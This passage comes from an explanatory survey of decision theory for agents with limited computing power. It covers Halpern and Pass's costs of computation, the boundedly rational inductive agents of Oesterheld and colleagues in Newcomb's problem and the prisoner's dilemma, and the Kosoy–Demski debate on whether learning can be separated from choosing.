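This approach gives the probabilities in *P* a meaning, because one can infer them from the agent's choices between bets on mathematical claims. It does not tell an agent what those probabilities should be, nor does it explain the graph. The agent and her twin may both defect in some impossible states, while she defects alone in others. The weights on these states measure how strongly she associates the two choices, but not whether her twin's choice depends on hers.

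### Charging for computation

In *I Don't Want to Think About It Now* (2011), the computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Rafael Pass address Savage's question about the time and effort that thinking takes. In their model, an agent chooses a program, and her utility depends on both the program's output and the resources it uses.

Suppose she wins $10 for naming a remote digit correctly. A program that guesses has a 10% chance of winning, so it is worth $1 if guessing is free. A program that calculates the digit is worth $10 minus the cost of running it. She should therefore calculate the digit only if doing so costs less than $9.

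But the 10% is itself a probability for a mathematical claim, since logic determines whether a program that always answers "7" wins or loses. More generally, the agent needs to estimate programs' outputs and running times before running them. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) notes that Halpern and Pass's agents still assign probabilities to the outputs of unfinished computations. It objects that estimates made with limited computing power cannot be expected to follow the laws of probability, because following those laws also takes computation.

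*How to Decide How to Decide How to* (Lipman 1991) begins with the criticism that it seems inconsistent to model an agent of limited rationality by assuming that she chooses the best decision procedure. Finding that procedure may be harder than solving the original problem. If her limits also apply to that search, she needs a procedure for choosing procedures, then another for choosing that one, and so on in a regress.

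One can stop the regress by leaving the choice to a designer. The computer scientist Stuart Russell and his colleagues call a program boundedly optimal if, roughly, it does best among the programs available under some computational limit. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) points out that such programs are generally hard to design, and that the designer may run into the same paradoxes as the agent.

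Halpern and Pass thus count computation against an agent's utility, but they take the probabilities in *P* as given. They also do not explain subjunctive dependence. In their games, each player looks for the best program while holding the other players' programs fixed, so an agent who considers changing her program assumes that her twin's program stays the same.

### Promises and tests

Oesterheld and colleagues' theory describes how a limited agent should learn from a long series of decisions, rather than what it should do in a single one. They doubt that any theory could tell people what odds to accept when betting with a colleague on Goldbach's conjecture.

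One of their examples shows why the ordinary theory fails even for an agent with unlimited computing power. The agent has two options. The first pays 0.5 for certain. The second pays 1 if the agent's program chooses the first option in this same problem, and 0 otherwise. A logically omniscient agent would know which option it was going to choose. If it were going to choose the first, the second would be worth 1, so it should choose the second instead. If it were going to choose the second, the second would be worth 0, so it should choose the first instead. So no deterministic agent can know the value of both options in this problem and also take the better one.

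Oesterheld and colleagues avoid the contradiction by defining rewards only for the options the agent takes. In each round, the agent chooses an option, estimates its reward on a scale from 0 to 1, and then receives the reward. They compare the agent with a set of *hypotheses*, which are programs that recommend an option in each round and promise a reward for it. The set might contain every program that runs within a time limit.

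The agent is a *boundedly rational inductive agent*, or BRIA, if it meets two requirements:

- In the long run, its average estimate is no higher than its average reward.
- If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate in infinitely many rounds, the agent must have tested the hypothesis by following its recommendations. Over the tests, the running total of rewards minus promises must fall towards minus infinity.

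Under the second requirement, an agent may keep rejecting a hypothesis's attractive promises only if it has good evidence that the hypothesis does not fulfill them.

In the example, one hypothesis always recommends the safe option and promises 0.5. Each test yields exactly 0.5, so the hypothesis's total stays at zero however often the agent tests it. The agent can therefore estimate less than 0.5 in only finitely many rounds. Since its estimates can't exceed its rewards on average, it must earn at least 0.5 per round in the long run. The other option yields 0 whenever the agent takes it, so the agent must take the safe option in almost all rounds, and it never has to consider what the other option would have yielded.

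The same criterion gives a sensible answer to Savage's problem. Suppose that in each round, the agent can either take a fixed payment or bet on a new remote binary digit of pi. The bet pays 1 if the digit is 1 and nothing if it is 0. One hypothesis always recommends the bet and promises 0.49. If the agent can't predict the digits, its tests of this hypothesis earn 0.5 on average, which is more than promised, so it must eventually stop rejecting the hypothesis. The same is true of any other promise below 0.5. The agent learns to prefer the bet to a payment of 0.4, and a payment of 0.6 to the bet, even if it didn't start with these preferences.

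Oesterheld and colleagues prove that such agents exist by constructing one with an auction. Each hypothesis has an account and bids the reward it promises, or its whole balance if that is smaller. The agent follows the highest bidder and uses the bid as its estimate of the reward. The winner pays its bid and receives the reward. In round *n*, the *i*th hypothesis also receives a small allowance, such as 1/(*n* × *i*²).

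Each hypothesis's allowances add up to infinity over time, so even one that has failed repeatedly can build up enough for another test. But the total allowance for all hypotheses in round *n* is only about 1.64/*n*. No account can fall below zero, so the agent's total estimates can exceed its total rewards by at most the sum of all allowances. After a million rounds, that sum is about 24, or 0.000024 per round.

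The agent needs slightly more computing time than the hypotheses it considers. Oesterheld and colleagues show that this is unavoidable, apart from trivial cases.

### What such an agent does in Newcomb's problem

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* proves a theorem about options with a guaranteed payoff. Suppose that in every round the agent can quickly identify an option that pays at least *L* whenever the agent takes it. A BRIA that considers all efficiently computable hypotheses then earns at least *L* per round on average in the long run. The proof uses a hypothesis that recommends this option and promises *L*. Because the option always pays at least *L* when taken, the agent can reject the hypothesis only finitely many times.

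The theorem applies to a repeated Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor if the payoffs are divided by $1,001,000 so that they lie between 0 and 1. The agent then gets 0.999 each time it takes one box and 0.001 each time it takes both. The theorem guarantees an average of at least 0.999, so the agent must take one box in almost all rounds. If the predictor errs 1% of the time in a way the agent can't foresee, a similar theorem for unpredictable payoffs applies. One-boxing is then worth 0.989 on average and two-boxing 0.011, and the agent still learns to take one box.

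A hypothesis that recommends taking both boxes and promises a reward of 1 loses almost everything it bids in each test. Its allowances must then add up to about 1 again before the next test. Even if the hypothesis is first on the list, the number of rounds grows about 2.7-fold in that time, so its tests become very rare.

Oesterheld and colleagues say that their agents generally make the same choices as EDT in such problems. But the agents don't need the conditional probabilities that EDT uses, and Oesterheld and colleagues know of no formal account of how to assign those probabilities in Newcomb-like problems. For a long series of similar decisions, their criterion replaces equation (4) and requires neither *P* nor a dependency graph.

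The result depends on the predictor foreseeing the agent's tests. Suppose the predictor knows only what the agent usually does, and the agent usually takes one box. When the agent tests two-boxing, the predictor does not expect it, so the closed box is full and the agent gets the maximum reward of 1. The hypothesis that predicted a reward of 1 was therefore correct, so the agent can't keep rejecting it and can't settle on one-boxing. Exploration caused the same problem for agents that choose by conditional expectation.

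Two such agents can also learn to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma, even though each cares only about the current round. With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, an agent can guarantee itself 1 by defecting. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for any combination of outcomes that gives both players more than this, including steady cooperation, some pair of BRIAs settles arbitrarily close to it. For cooperation to last, a hypothesis that recommends defecting and promises 2.5 must fail its tests, so the other player must often defect in the rounds when it is tested. Some standard learning methods, such as minimising regret, always lead to defection.

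The theorem shows that cooperation is possible but does not guarantee it, since other pairs of BRIAs settle into worse outcomes. An FDT agent who represents herself and her twin with a single node cooperates from the start.

The theory has other limitations. Its guarantees hold only in the long run, so it doesn't determine what someone who faces Newcomb's problem once should do. The agent must also keep testing any hypothesis that repeatedly promises more reward than the agent expects, which would be disastrous if such a hypothesis recommended pressing a button that destroys the world. The theory also doesn't assign probabilities to mathematical claims. Oesterheld and colleagues leave open whether a stronger criterion could also make an agent's beliefs coherent in the way a logical inductor's are.

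### Can learning and choosing be separated?

The researcher Vanessa Kosoy objects to how FDT and its rivals frame the problem. Commenting on Finnveden's *Formalising decision theory is hard* (2019), she wrote that decision theorists assume they can separate learning a model of the world from using it to make choices. They take a certain kind of model as given, such as a causal graph, and argue about how to use it. Kosoy thinks a kind of model is meaningful only together with a method for learning models of that kind.

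She argues that any reinforcement learner in a repeated Newcomb's problem learns to take one box because doing so brings in more money. Such a learner looks like a causal decision theorist who has come to believe that taking one box makes the money appear, though the "causes" in its model are not physical.

She also considers a repeated version of XOR blackmail, the case with the termites and the letter. Her agent uses *incomplete models*, which describe some features of the world and leave others open, and looks for the policy with the best guaranteed result. Suppose that termites appear in 1% of rounds and cost $1,000,000. In one model, this happens whatever the agent does, so never paying guarantees an average loss of no more than $10,000. In another, there are no termites whenever the agent pays after receiving a letter. No observation can refute this second model, because if the agent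 would pay, the predictor sends a letter only when there are no termites. But the model leaves open whether a letter will arrive, so under it the agent could still lose $1,000,000 in every round. The agent therefore relies on the first model and refuses to pay, as FDT also recommends.

Equation (4) is clearly open to this objection because it takes the dependency graph as an input. Yudkowsky and Soares treat the lack of a method for learning the graph as an open problem, but Kosoy considers it a reason not to start from such an equation.

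Kosoy's approach has limits too. Her agent does not pay in counterfactual mugging, because none of its models includes a predictor that responds to what the agent would have done if the coin had landed differently. She doubts any agent could learn this from observation. But if the agent can commit itself in advance, it can observe the predictor's behaviour. Kosoy is also unsure how to handle cooperation between agents who reason alike.

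Demski strongly agreed that learning and decision theory belong together. He was less satisfied with commitments, because an agent might make them before it knew enough about the world to do so wisely. Kosoy answered that the commitments should expire after a finite time.

They disagreed mainly about a predictor with much less computing power than the agent. Kosoy said that if the predictor learns from the agent's past choices, the agent will take one box to keep the closed box full in future. Demski pointed out that this depends on how much the agent cares about the future. With the usual payoffs, taking both boxes today gains $1,000 and may cost $1,000,000 next time. An agent that values money at the next encounter less than a thousandth as much as money today will therefore take both. Kosoy replied that such an agent simply prefers the immediate gain.

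Demski then imagined a predictor that has the agent's source code and forecasts even the first choice well, because it has learned by reasoning about similar problems. An agent who predictably takes one box would then earn more in the first round, so impatience can't justify taking both. He also considered an agent facing its last such problem. It has no future rewards to protect, so it takes both boxes, and a predictor who predicts this leaves the closed box empty. If the agent knows in advance which round will be the last, it also has less reason to take one box in the round before, and the same reasoning can extend back to the first round.

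Kosoy doubted that a good agent has to do well against every weak predictor. She had once joked about a "predictor" with one line of code that always defects and is labeled as defecting only because it knows its opponent will.

The theory Demski later developed with Oesterheld and Conitzer meets Kosoy's demand for repeated problems, since its agents learn what to choose from their earlier choices. But the strongest case for FDT is a single encounter with a twin, in which an agent has no earlier rounds to learn from. Demski hoped the agent could learn instead from similar but simpler problems that it has only reasoned about. It would need to know which problems are similar enough to its own, and Levinstein and Soares had already noted that nobody has a full theory of when two algorithms are similar.
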